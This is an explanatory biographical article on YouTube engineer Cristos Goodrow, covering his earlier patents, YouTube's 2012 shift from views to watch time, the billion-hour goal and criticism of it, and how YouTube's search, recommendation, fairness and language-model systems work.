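# Cristos Goodrow: His Career from Search Engineering to YouTube's Recommendations

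## Goodrow's work before YouTube

Cristos Goodrow is a Google engineer who took charge of YouTube's search and recommendation systems in early 2011 and later became a vice president of engineering. The Artificial Intelligence podcast, which interviewed him in January 2020, gave his title as head of Search and Discovery, the part of YouTube that answers searches and recommends videos. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cristos Goodrow*, a transcript of that interview, the host says YouTube had about 1.9 billion users, who watched more than a billion hours of video a day. Nobody can look through billions of videos by hand, so what people watch depends a good deal on the software Goodrow's teams write and the measure of success they give it.

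When a viewer types a query into YouTube's search, the system finds videos to match. Goodrow's simplest example was checking whether a word occurs in a video's title, though he added that the system also notes which videos people go on to watch after a given query. A recommendation system picks videos without a query. It does so on the homepage, which is personalised and appears when a viewer opens YouTube, and in Up Next, the list of suggested videos shown while another video is playing. In early 2011 YouTube judged its success mainly by views, meaning the number of video starts it counted. Goodrow's work also often involves the term "classifier", which means a trained model that sorts items into categories. People label some examples, such as videos that break a rule and videos that do not, and the model learns from them to sort unlabelled items.

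### Education and employers

The fullest list of Goodrow's degrees and jobs comes from a weak source, me.sh's *Cristos Goodrow*, an automated profile with no dates or references. It lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from Cornell University, a master's in mathematics from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and undergraduate study of mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. All three entries are unconfirmed, and it is unclear how the Berkeley entry fits with the Cornell degree. Goodrow touched on his studies in passing on the Lex Fridman Podcast. While talking about book covers, he mentioned the maths books he still had from his student days and brought up *Classical Recursion Theory*, an advanced text on what computers can and cannot calculate. He therefore probably studied mathematics seriously, but the remark doesn't establish where he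 studied or what degree he took.

The profile first lists Goodrow as a senior consultant at Accenture, then as a mathematician at Red Pepper Software, which made planning software for manufacturers, and at Inquira, which made search software for customer service. It also lists him as senior software architect at Impresse, director of engineering at Tealeaf and DemandTec, and director of search engine software at A9, Amazon's search company.

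Two of these entries use company names that date from after Goodrow had left. The profile credits him with work at "IBM Tealeaf", but IBM bought Tealeaf only in 2012, when he was already at YouTube. It also lists Accenture, which took that name in 2001, more than two years after Goodrow's first patent application with a later employer. A database probably replaced the old company names with newer ones, so the errors give little reason to doubt that he held these jobs, but they are a reason to ignore the profile's glowing account of what he achieved in them.

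Patents are better evidence. Patent Leaderboard's *Cristos J. Goodrow* lists twelve US patents that name him as an inventor: four from Impresse, one from DemandTec and seven from Google. Jeffrey Winner is a co-inventor on all five Impresse and DemandTec patents, so it is fairly safe to assume that both companies employed the same Goodrow. The patents confirm that he worked at Impresse and DemandTec and show roughly when, but they don't give his job titles. The posts at Accenture, Red Pepper, Inquira, Tealeaf and A9 are unconfirmed. The A9 post matters most, because if Goodrow was a director there, he was running search engineering before he joined Google.

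### Planning print jobs

At Impresse, a company in Sunnyvale, California, Goodrow worked on how to run a factory whose circumstances keep changing. He and four colleagues filed a patent application on 4 December 1998, and the patent office granted the patent, *Dynamic creation of workflows from deterministic models of real world processes* (Smirnov, Nelson and colleagues, 2001), on 21 August 2001. The patent does not show what each inventor contributed or whether the company ever sold the invention.

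A manufacturing workflow specifies which machine does each job and in what order. In older systems, people wrote workflows in advance and picked one when an order came in. If a shop had only a few, it often had to use one that did not suit the day's conditions, but adding more meant that somebody had to maintain them all and choose among them. Smirnov and colleagues proposed software that instead keeps a single description of the shop and works out a workflow from it whenever an order arrives or conditions change.

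The description is a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. Some points stand for things, such as a printed cover, and others stand for tasks, such as binding. Things and tasks alternate along every path. Without any extra rules, this arrangement specifies that a task can start only when all the things that feed into it are available, and that any one of the tasks leading to a thing is enough to produce it.

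The Impresse patent uses a print shop as an example and works backwards from the finished book. Either of two cutting processes can trim the book to size, but both need bound material, which either of two binding processes can make from a printed cover and a printed body. Either of two printing processes can make the cover, and any of four can make the body once another step has converted the body's file into a printable image. Not counting the conversion, there are as many as 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 ways to make one book, and the graph represents all of them with ten tasks.

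When an order comes in, a program called the scheduler looks for complete routes through the graph, drops those that depend on a process already at capacity, and picks one of the rest. The owner can have it pick any route that works, the cheapest, or the one that brings in the most value. If a machine breaks down, the software updates the graph and the scheduler chooses again. The owner can also decide how detailed the graph is. Printing can be one task, three tasks for three machines, or nine if it matters who operates which machine.

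Goodrow's other Impresse patents are similar to this one. *Method and apparatus for creating adaptive workflows* (Smirnov, Flight and colleagues, 2003) pairs the scheduler with a second program that monitors the tasks as they run. Judging by their titles, the remaining two deal with order promising (telling a customer what the factory can commit to) and with aggregate production plans.

### Updating shop prices

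At DemandTec, which made pricing software for retailers, Goodrow, Winner and three others filed a patent application on 2 October 2002. The patent office published it on 20 May 2004 as Girotto, Venkatraman and colleagues' *Method and apparatus for providing price updates* (2004) and granted the patent on 8 February 2005. A retail chain may have to set prices for thousands of items in thousands of stores, and every week costs change, competitors change their prices and new products arrive. The system reprices only the items these changes affect, plus any others that the chain's rules then require it to reprice.

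It begins with a filter. A change becomes a "trigger" only if it passes a threshold, for instance a rise of more than 5% in what the retailer pays for a product. The system can record smaller changes and add them to later ones. Each trigger has a priority and an action, and Girotto and colleagues give these sample settings:

| Trigger | Priority | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product's cost changes | 1 | Change the price to match the change in cost |
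| A competitor changes its price | 2 | Bring the price within a set range of the competitor's |
| A new product arrives | 3 | Set the price at cost plus 15% |

The system carries out actions from lowest to highest priority, so a higher-priority action overwrites a lower-priority one. If two actions of equal priority conflict, the system uses the higher price.

Business rules govern how the prices of different products relate to each other. A rule might require a large pack to cost less per unit than a small one, or all flavours of one brand in one size to have the same price. Girotto and colleagues give an example with sixteen products, covering two brands, each in two flavours and four sizes. When the cost of one product rises, its price rises too. The other flavour of that brand in the same size must then have the same price, so a cost increase on one product can change the price of another.

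Sometimes no set of prices satisfies every rule. The system then starts with the most important rules, changes prices to reduce violations as far as it can, and records the violations that remain. It adds the next most important rules and repeats the process without increasing violations of the first group. Finally, it looks for the fewest price changes that give the same result. This tie-break is a business decision that favours the retailer over the shopper. People also choose the thresholds and the order of importance, and no part of the system learns from data.

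### Google Product Search

The next dated trace of Goodrow's work comes more than seven and a half years after the DemandTec application. The me.sh profile lists A9 between DemandTec and Google, which would fill part of the gap. On 28 May 2010, Goodrow and a colleague, Fei Xiao, filed the application for *Learning characteristics for extraction of information from web pages*, a Google patent granted on 7 May 2013. He was therefore very probably working at Google by May 2010, though the date he joined is unknown.

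The patent is easiest to understand in the context of Google Product Search, the team from which he reportedly came to YouTube. Google had launched Product Search in 2002 under the name Froogle. A shopper typed in a product and got a list of offers from different shops with their prices. Google could get the product details in two ways. Shops could send a feed, a file listing their products and prices, through a Google service called Merchant Center, or Google's software could read the shops' web pages. Many shops already sent feeds, according to Google's *Rich snippets for shopping sites* (2010). *Methods and systems for information extraction*, an earlier Google patent that doesn't name Goodrow, covers a search engine that recognises a shopping page and extracts the price and picture.

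Neither the feeds nor the pages are quite good enough alone. Shops tend to send feeds on a schedule, so the prices in them can be out of date, and a good feed costs money to prepare. The pages are more up to date, but every shop lays them out differently and a single page may show a dozen prices.

Xiao and Goodrow use the feeds to learn how to read the pages. Suppose that a shop's feed lists a kettle at $29.99, and that the kettle's page shows this figure twice, once in large type under the product's name and once in a strip of other offers. From that page alone the software cannot tell which figure is the kettle's price. So it collects the candidates from all the pages it has for that shop and computes weights for their properties, which in this example would include type size and position. The figure under the name matches the feed on page after page, while the one in the strip matches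 only by accident, and the weights come to favour large type under the name. The software can then find the price on any page of that shop's site, including pages for products that the feed leaves out. (The kettle is only an illustration. Xiao and Goodrow write more generally of "data variables of interest", but the patent's classification under commerce suggests that they had prices and similar facts in mind.)

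The system in the Google patent learns from examples. Nobody has to label pages by hand, because the feed already contains the right answers. At Impresse and DemandTec, people had to describe the factory or write the pricing rules themselves. Learning from examples is much closer to what Goodrow's teams later did at YouTube.

Xiao and Goodrow (2016) have a second patent with the same title, granted on 13 September 2016. Google filed for it on 9 April 2013, two years after Goodrow's move, but this doesn't show that he was still working on shopping. His other five Google patents are about recommending media.

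Goodrow's documented search work at Google before YouTube is about shopping. Neither the patents nor the accounts of his career show him working on general web search. In November 2010, while he was at Google, the company began to show prices, availability and reviews with shopping sites in its ordinary search results, and shops could supply this information through the same Merchant Center feeds, but there is no known evidence that he worked on that feature.

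*OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* is the source for both Goodrow's time on Product Search and the date of his move to YouTube, February 2011. It is a critical essay that retells the story from *Measure What Matters*, a book by the investor John Doerr. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits what else is known. Goodrow was patenting ways to read shop pages in May 2010, so he plausibly worked on Product Search. He also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had been at YouTube for eight years, which fits the February 2011 date if he was counting full years. YouTube had around eight hundred people when he joined. He took responsibility for search and discovery, and by September 2011 he was arguing that YouTube should aim for watch time instead of views.

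## Replacing views with watch time, 2011 to 2016

When Goodrow took over search and recommendations, YouTube had recently applied machine learning to its recommendations to get as many clicks as possible. Views rose sharply. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, which draws on a 2015 interview, Goodrow said his team came to distrust the increase. People were hopping from video to video instead of finishing them, partly because the recommendations were often a poor fit. The article gives the example of a viewer who searches for footage of a recent fight and clicks on a video whose thumbnail shows a punch landing. The video only shows a man in his living room talking about the fight, so the viewer leaves and tries another. YouTube counts each failed attempt as a view.

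For example, one viewer might click on five misleading videos and give up on each after ten seconds, while another might watch a single ten-minute video to the end.

| | Views | Watch time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five misleading videos, ten seconds each | 5 | 50 seconds |
| One video, ten minutes | 1 | 600 seconds |

The first visit is five times as successful as the second when measured by views, but the second is twelve times as successful when measured by watch time. People decide whether to click before they have seen any of the video, so views mostly measure how well a video advertises itself. Software that maximises views will favour videos that do this well, and people who make videos for a living will learn to produce them.

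### The case for watch time

*Stretch*, chapter 14 of Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), gives the fullest account of what followed. Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive from 2014, take turns telling the story. It is a success story in a book that promotes the goal-setting method they used.

Goodrow credits Jim McFadden, an engineer in Google's research group, with the recommendation engine. McFadden was building a system to fill Up Next, and it seemed likely to increase views substantially. Goodrow's contribution was to ask whether views were the right thing to increase. In September 2011 he emailed his boss and YouTube's leadership under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". The email itself was milder, proposing that YouTube aim for more watch time, all else being equal.

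Many people at Google disliked the idea of replacing views with watch time. Google's search engine was supposed to send people to the right website as fast as possible, so trying to keep them on YouTube longer seemed to go against what the company did well. The change would also reduce views, the number that video creators followed most closely. It would cost YouTube money too, at least at first, because ads ran only before a video started, so fewer views meant fewer ads.

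Goodrow answered with a made-up case in which someone searches YouTube for how to tie a bow tie and finds two videos. One teaches it precisely in a minute. The other is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and the viewer may or may not be able to tie a bow tie by the end. His colleagues from Google Search wanted to rank the short video first. Goodrow wanted the long one first because he thought YouTube's job was to keep people engaged, and anyone who only wanted the instructions could still pick the short one.

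He went further and wrote that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video, or even two, than all of a one-minute video. This is the weak point of the argument, since somebody who is late for a wedding would surely be happier with the one-minute video. Whether people who watch for longer are happier is a question of fact, and YouTube could have asked them, as it later did in surveys. The company also had a commercial reason to believe they were happier, because more watching brought in more advertising, which attracted more creators, whose videos attracted more watching.

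The idea wasn't entirely new at YouTube either. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on the recommendation engine in 2010 and 2011, wrote in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* that one of his main tasks was to increase time spent on the site. Goodrow's proposal was more radical because he wanted watch time to replace views as the company's main measure of success.

### The change of March 2012

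Goodrow needed six months to win the argument. On 12 March 2012, YouTube announced the change to creators in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012). It compared recommending videos by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. YouTube warned that videos that failed to hold viewers would become less prominent and get fewer views over time. The new version of the recommendation software went live on 15 March.

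Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. "Everyone was about to go into therapy!" Goodrow told Business Insider. He gave the same 20% figure in a September 2021 essay on YouTube's blog. *YouTube Serves Up A Billion Hours Of Video A Day* (Nicas, 2017) put the fall in clicks at nearly 20% and attributed part of it to people staying with videos for longer. Goodrow said he swung between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people as before were visiting the site and that watch time was rising significantly.

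Some creators lost much of their audience, and their advertising income with it. They called YouTube to report that something was broken. Goodrow recalled one who had quit a job to make videos and now feared being unable to pay the mortgage. In his retelling, the caller admitted to making "misleading videos", though Goodrow conceded that "misleading" was his own word. He felt bad about the calls but thought viewers would be better off. The most popular creators, and those whose videos people watched to the end, kept their views.

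Later in 2012, YouTube explained in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that the software now tried to increase the time a viewer would spend on the next video and on the ones after it. Within months of the change, creators had started cutting their videos shorter so that more people would finish them, or padding them to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither tactic was likely to work.

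YouTube reported that watch time rose immediately after the change and kept rising. Business Insider, citing the trade magazine AdWeek, reported that average watch time had reached four minutes by May 2012, up from one minute a year earlier. The four-minute figure seems too high, because YouTube's own figures for 2012, about 4 billion views a day and over 4 billion hours a month, work out at roughly two minutes per view. People clearly watched more, but these figures don't show whether they were happier. YouTube took the extra watching as a sign that they were, which was the same assumption Goodrow had argued from.

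By the time of the 2015 interview, watch time was growing by 50% a year, according to the company. Goodrow was annoyed that the press kept comparing YouTube with Facebook by views, because Facebook counted a view after three seconds. He said that for every person on earth there were 100 hours of YouTube they would love to watch, and that his job was to help them find those hours.

### A billion hours a day

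YouTube managed its work through objectives and key results (OKRs). An objective is what a team wants to achieve, and the key results are the numbers used to measure whether it has succeeded. The method came from the chipmaker Intel, and Doerr introduced it at Google in 1999. Wojcicki and Goodrow recount that when Goodrow arrived at YouTube, a team of ten might write thirty or forty objectives a quarter and complete fewer than half. He made his teams cut their lists to three or four, as he had learned to do at Product Search.

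Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of YouTube, did something similar for the whole company. Google's teams usually set quarterly OKRs and treated 70% as a good score. Mehrotra told Masters of Scale, a business podcast, that this let a team break a promise to another team and still feel it had done well. He introduced six-week plans that teams had to complete in full, alongside more ambitious plans every 26 weeks.

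Mehrotra also set the goal that Goodrow spent the next four years working toward. In November 2012, at YouTube's annual leadership summit in Los Angeles, he told a few colleagues that he was about to announce a target of a billion hours of watch time a day, and asked how long it would take. They thought 2015 was too soon and that 2017 sounded odd, so just before he went on stage they settled on the end of 2016.

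Sources disagree about when YouTube adopted its billion-hour watch time goal. The Information places the decision in the fall of 2012 and credits Salar Kamangar, then chief executive, and his lieutenants. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026), which reports on a lawyer's questioning of Goodrow in court, gives 2013. According to Goodrow, Mehrotra announced the goal in November 2012 for the coming year, and it headed YouTube's annual objectives from 2013 to 2016. The dates therefore differ because YouTube chose the goal in 2012 but began working towards it in 2013.

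The book prints the OKR with most of its numbers blanked out. The objective is a billion hours a day by 2016. The key results include increasing watch time from search, the main app and television sets, increasing "kids' engagement" and gaming watch time, and launching a virtual-reality service. The virtual-reality item suggests this wording comes from one of the later years.

Mehrotra told Masters of Scale that people were watching around 100 million hours of YouTube a day when he set the goal of a billion. He justified the target by noting that it was 18% of the roughly 5.5 billion hours of television people watched each day. Growing tenfold in four years required growth of about 78% a year. At 50% a year, YouTube would have grown only fivefold. Nicas reported that optimistic forecasts at the time were for 400 million hours a day by the end of 2016.

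The published figures can be set against a steady 78% a year:

| End of year | Hours a day needed | Hours a day reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 100 million | about 100 million |
| 2014 | 316 million | over 300 million |
| 2015 | 562 million | over 500 million, at some point in the year |
| 2016 | 1 billion | 1 billion, reached in the fall |

The starting figure is a round number from memory. YouTube's 4 billion hours a month in 2012 comes to about 130 million a day, and from that level watch time had to grow about 65% a year.

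Wojcicki became chief executive in February 2014, and Mehrotra left that year to start a company. She could have dropped her predecessors' goal or added others of equal weight, and Goodrow believed that either would have made YouTube miss it. He brought 46 slides to their first briefing, and by the fifth he had made clear that YouTube was behind. Bloomberg later cited the book in reporting that YouTube was then a third of the way to the goal, but Wojcicki wrote that it was nearly a third of the way through the four years.

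She kept the goal and the server capacity that YouTube had reserved, which Google's infrastructure group wanted to renegotiate. She also split watch time into two factors, how many people watched each day and how long each person watched. YouTube was doing well on time per viewer, but its research found more room for growth in the number of viewers, and she preferred finding new viewers to "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube".

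Goodrow was responsible for meeting the goal. His name appeared beside it at every weekly staff meeting, and he had told Mehrotra early on that he would resign from Google if they missed the deadline. His engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and in 2016 they found around 150 of them. If each had added exactly 0.2%, the compounded gain would have been about 35%, less than half of the 78% that YouTube needed in a year. The rest had to come from larger improvements or from growth in the audience.

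In July 2016 growth was still too slow, but it picked up in September as people returned from their summer holidays. By early October Goodrow was sure YouTube would reach its goal. One Monday that fall he checked the graph and saw that YouTube had passed a billion hours over the weekend. Bloomberg reported that this happened in October. Daily views, which the switch to watch time had cut by a fifth, had also risen sharply over the four years.

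Goodrow announced the result on YouTube's blog on 27 February 2017, in a post titled *You know what's cool?*. He pointed out that one person would need over 100,000 years to watch a billion hours of video, and he thanked viewers and creators for the milestone. He wrote that watch time was a better way to tell whether a viewer had really enjoyed a video, and that choosing it had not been an easy decision. He signed the post as vice president of engineering. He had been an engineering director in the 2015 interview, so he was promoted while the company was working toward the goal.

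### Watch time as a target

A measure can stop being a good guide once people start aiming for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. This had happened to views. Watch time is harder to fake because the viewer has to stay, but people also stay with videos that make them angry or frightened, or because it's late and they can't be bothered to stop. Software that selects for watch time will also pick those videos.

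Mehrotra told Masters of Scale that YouTube's goal of a billion hours of watch time a day had "an obvious flaw", since it wasn't clear that watching that much was good for people. He said that he and his colleagues regularly asked themselves whether it was. Wojcicki called the goal "a religion at YouTube" and feared that it could do harm if managed badly.

Mark Bergen of Bloomberg published the most detailed criticism in April 2019, in an investigation that also ran in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. Over twenty current and former employees said YouTube's leaders were unable or unwilling to act on warnings about false and extreme videos because they feared reducing engagement. One former senior manager said staff had been so focused on hitting their goals that they paid little attention to anything else. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy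 engineer who left Google in 2016, had proposed keeping videos that came close to breaking YouTube's rules on the site but no longer recommending them. The proposal went to YouTube's head of policy and was rejected, but YouTube adopted much the same rule in January 2019.

Zunger spoke on the record, and YouTube's later change of course counts in his favour. But Bergen gave no reason for the rejection, so the episode doesn't prove that the billion-hour goal caused it. Many of the other sources were anonymous. Goodrow does not appear in the article, and nothing in it shows that he turned down such a proposal.

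A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above all else. She said it had spent the previous two years working on its content problems, and that since 2017 its recommendations had used a measure called "responsibility", which included viewer survey results. She added that extreme content generally did not do well on the site. YouTube declined to give details of the measure, which made the defence hard to check.

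Goodrow's best evidence in YouTube's defense is a decision it made while pursuing its watch-time goal. YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks the policy had reduced watch time by half a percent, more than twice the size of the small gains his engineers were looking for. YouTube kept the policy anyway, and after three months watch time had recovered and then risen. The company did sometimes accept a loss, but this one was temporary, so the case doesn't show whether it would have accepted a permanent one. Goodrow also wrote that after 2012 they "never did anything without measuring impact on watch time", and that anything likely to slow progress first needed an estimate of the effect and internal agreement. A proposal to make recommendations safer therefore faced these extra requirements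 if it was likely to reduce watch time.

He later gave up the claim that more watching is better by definition. "Not all watchtime is equal," he wrote in the 2021 essay on YouTube's blog, admitting that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube had begun to consider viewers' satisfaction in 2015, a year before it reached the billion hours. It took much longer to settle on the new measure than on the old one. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, April 2019) reported that the company was still working out what "quality" meant.

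## The search and recommendation systems his teams ran

In January 2020 Goodrow was running search and discovery as a vice president of engineering. He was still a vice president when he published the essay *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), and The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) gives him the same title at the time of his February 2026 testimony. The title doesn't show whether he still ran all of search and discovery, and his position in late 2026 is unclear.

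YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008, three years before Goodrow arrived, and he credits Jim McFadden with the engine behind Up Next. Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial; youth ad-revenue study probed*, therefore gives him too much credit by calling him "the executive who built the algorithm". Goodrow told the Lex Fridman Podcast that outsiders use the word "algorithm" for what is actually a collection of systems made of code, trained models and hand-written rules, none of which would work without viewers to react to.

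### Search

YouTube's search uses technology from Google. It checks titles and notes what people watch after a query, and it can also match by meaning. It can add words that the uploader left out. For example, if the software recognises a soccer match, it can add "soccer" to a video whose title and description never mention the sport.

Titles still mattered a lot. Goodrow recalled an important World of Warcraft competition that YouTube streamed live. Nobody could find it by searching for the name of the game, because the title gave only the match number and the two teams. He said a plain title also helps people choose, since someone who searches for World of Warcraft will probably skip the one result that doesn't mention it.

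The software could not make up for a poor title by analysing the video itself. In 2020 Goodrow said it could recognise soccer but probably couldn't tell Manchester United from a children's team. YouTube had been trying to summarise videos in words or labels for at least eight years, and he thought it was less than a quarter of the way to that goal.

### Learning from what people watch

At first YouTube listed its most popular videos on a single "Trending" page. In his essay on YouTube's blog, Goodrow gave the example of someone who mostly watches cooking videos but is shown sports and music because those have the most views. Few people watched the videos on that page, and most viewing came from searches and from links on other sites. By 2021 recommendations accounted for more viewing than either search or channel subscriptions.

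The first serious attempt to do better was collaborative filtering, which recommends a video because people who watched the same things also watched it. The system observes which videos the same person watches close together and builds what Goodrow called the "related graph". The more people who watch two videos close together, the nearer those videos are in the graph.

Suppose that three viewers have each watched some of these four videos in one sitting:

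| | Tennis final | Serving lesson | Jazz concert | Bread recipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | no | yes |
| Cara | yes | yes | no | no |

YouTube now has to choose between the jazz concert and the bread recipe for Cara. Each has one view, so they are equally popular. Ana, who watched the jazz concert, also watched both videos Cara has seen, the tennis final and the serving lesson, so the concert has two links to Cara's history. Ben, who watched the bread recipe, also watched the tennis final but not the serving lesson, so the recipe has only one link, and YouTube recommends the concert.

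The same choice can start from the viewers. Goodrow suggested thinking of a viewer as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every video on YouTube. If 1 stands for a watched video and 0 for an unwatched one, Ana is (1, 1, 1, 0), Ben is (1, 0, 0, 1) and Cara is (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the number of videos two people share, which is two for Cara and Ana and one for Cara and Ben. Ana is closer, and the jazz concert is the only video she has watched that Cara hasn't. (The real system works with billions of videos and would want far more evidence than one shared viewer. Goodrow didn't explain how it measures closeness.)

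The system can recommend videos without information about their topic or language. A researcher once told Goodrow that YouTube could not possibly serve bilingual people well. She searched for an academic topic in English and got English suggestions, then searched for a baklava recipe in Turkish and got Turkish ones. The graph had grouped the videos by language because that is how people watch them.

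Links between videos are only as reliable as the viewing behind them. Goodrow said that some people and automated programs try to create false links for profit. Genuine links often begin with a search, since people tend to find the videos they watch together that way. A badly titled video is therefore found less often in search and then recommended less often.

Following the graph too closely also gives people too many similar videos. YouTube first addressed this with a rule against showing more than three videos in a row from one channel. It later grouped similar videos into clusters and measured how likely the viewers of one cluster were to watch another, very different one. If science viewers are more likely to watch jazz than videos about backyard railroads, the system can occasionally offer them jazz. Adding random videos instead would not have helped, because a random video probably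 isn't even in the viewer's language.

Goodrow told the podcast that he had worked at YouTube for seven years before he learned that it had University of Southern California football games from the 1970s, and he asked what was broken about that. A year later, in the essay, he used the university's football as an example of the system working well. After he watched one classic highlight, it recommended others from his youth.

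The system can also spread a video beyond its first viewers. If they like it, the system shows it to others who are a little like them, and it keeps widening the audience until people stop liking the video. Goodrow explained the success of a science video about 96 million black balls on a reservoir this way. According to the podcast's host, that video had 38 million views within days.

Up Next has to allow for viewers who want more on the subject they are watching and for those who are ready for something else, such as the latest video from a channel they follow. Two logged-in people watching the same video will therefore usually see quite different suggestions.

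Goodrow's patents from these years suggest another way to connect videos. Patent Leaderboard lists two, granted in 2013 and 2014, on "cross media type recommendations" based on "identified entities". Judging by the title, the software identifies the people or things an item is about and uses them to recommend items of another kind, perhaps a film to someone who has played a song from it. Three more, granted between 2017 and 2024, cover recommending "user-generated mediasets", presumably collections such as playlists. Kun Zhang and Yu He are co-inventors on all five, and Daniel J. Clancy on the first two. The patents don't show that YouTube used any of these inventions.

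### Ranking and valued watch time

YouTube has too many videos to examine each one closely for every viewer. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes how the site handled this with two models. The first narrowed millions of videos down to hundreds of candidates. The second used more information about each candidate and ranked them by predicted watch time. Goodrow did not co-write the paper, but the ranking followed the principle he had argued for in 2011.

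By then YouTube was looking beyond watch time. On the podcast, Goodrow recalled flicking through television channels late one night, ending up watching the action film *Under Siege 2*, and wishing afterwards that he had gone to bed or read a book.

Likes, shares and subscriptions help the system recommend videos, but people use them in different ways. Some viewers told YouTube that they never subscribed because they couldn't afford it, although subscribing is free. Others subscribed to channels they didn't intend to watch, as a kind of "high five" to the creator. The system has to learn what each signal means for each person. If someone shares every video, including the bad ones, the system gives little weight to that person's shares.

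YouTube surveys viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars and sometimes to explain a low or high rating. Goodrow said YouTube asks people the next day, when they have had time to regret what they watched. Valued watch time is the time people spend on videos that they rate four or five stars. If someone watches a 20-minute lecture and gives it five stars, then spends 40 minutes on a video and gives it two, the watch time is 60 minutes and the valued watch time is 20.

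Most people never answer a survey, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would respond. To test the model, engineers hold back some answers during training and compare them with the predictions. The system can then favour videos that a viewer is likely to rate highly, as well as ones they are likely to click on and keep watching.

The surveys improve on watch time because a viewer can now tell YouTube that an hour was wasted. But the held-back answers used to test the predictions all come from people who chose to respond, so they can't show whether the predictions are right for people who ignore surveys. Goodrow also didn't publish any accuracy figures. Each rating applies to only one video, so someone could give five stars to each of ten videos and still wish they had stopped after three.

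### Testing changes

YouTube tests almost every change to its systems in an A/B experiment first, giving one group of viewers the new version while a comparable group keeps the old one. Goodrow said these experiments last from a week to several months and measure hundreds of variables, each with a confidence interval, a range that shows how much of a difference could be due to chance. Good signs include more five-star ratings and fewer people dismissing the videos they are offered. YouTube also looks at the effect on channels and sometimes invites people in to talk about a change.

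Somebody has to decide which variables matter most. With the usual 95% intervals, about ten out of 200 would seem to move even if a change did nothing, and real effects can point in opposite directions. When asked what success looks like, Goodrow first named viewers coming back on another day, because people don't return to things they find no value in. His second answer was the star ratings, which are a good addition because people also return out of habit.

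This kind of experiment also misses some benefits. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which Goodrow co-wrote, examines exploration, the practice of deliberately recommending videos the system knows little about. Ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no gain in engagement, or even a loss, because some of the unfamiliar videos do poorly and lower engagement immediately, while a good one becomes available to recommend to everybody, including the test's comparison group. Su and colleagues designed experiments to measure how exploration enlarges the stock of videos and how a larger stock affects viewers in the long run. They ran them on a short-video service with billions of users, which they did not name.

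### Measuring fairness

A recommender can also treat the people who make videos unfairly. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a Google recommender ranked one group of items too low even when users wanted them. Goodrow is the last of the eleven authors. The paper doesn't describe his contribution or name the product, which was probably YouTube. He ran YouTube's recommendations at the time, and later wrote that in 2017 YouTube had begun checking its models for fairness to groups such as LGBTQ+ people.

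The paper's basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the probability that the model ranks an item the user clicked above another relevant item that was available but that the user didn't click. To avoid rewarding clickbait, Beutel and colleagues compare the two groups only at equal levels of engagement after the click.

One of their examples shows how a single accuracy figure can hide unfairness. Two groups, A and B, have three items each. In the first case, the model ranks the items A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1. In the second, it ranks them A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1. The clicked item is fourth in both rankings, but only in the second are all the items above it from the other group.

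| Items ranked below the clicked one | User clicks A1 | User clicks B1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All other items | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Items from the same group | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Items from the other group | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The overall accuracy is the same, but in the second case every item from group A ranks above the item from group B that the user wanted. The paper therefore measures accuracy separately for pairs within a group and pairs across groups.

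Ordinary click records are a poor basis for these comparisons because people click more on items near the top. For a small share of requests, the researchers picked two relevant items at random, showed them in second and third place in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. They used half of these results to retrain the ranking model and the other half to test it. The retraining added a penalty that grew if the model was better at predicting clicks for one group than for the other.

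The group they studied made up about 0.2% of all items. The percentages below show how much higher the model's accuracy was when the clicked item came from outside the group:

| Pairs compared | Original model | Retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Both items from the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Items from different groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The penalty targeted pairs from different groups and nearly closed the gap for those pairs, partly because accuracy fell for items outside the group. The new model also showed the group's items more often than their click rates alone would justify, which the researchers considered a reasonable tradeoff. Overall engagement stayed about the same in most live tests, although changes to such a small group could hardly have affected it much. The method only affects ranking, so it doesn't help items that never become candidates.

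### Language models

YouTube has since begun to choose candidates with a version of Gemini, Google's language model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which YouTube was already using for long videos and Shorts, its short-video format. Goodrow is one of the paper's 23 authors but is not among its eleven core contributors. Each video gets a "Semantic ID", a short series of codes based on its content, and similar videos get similar codes. Engineers train the model on viewing histories and video descriptions to generate the codes of videos that a viewer is likely to want next. The training also gives similar codes to videos that people often watch together, so the new system still uses the idea behind collaborative filtering.

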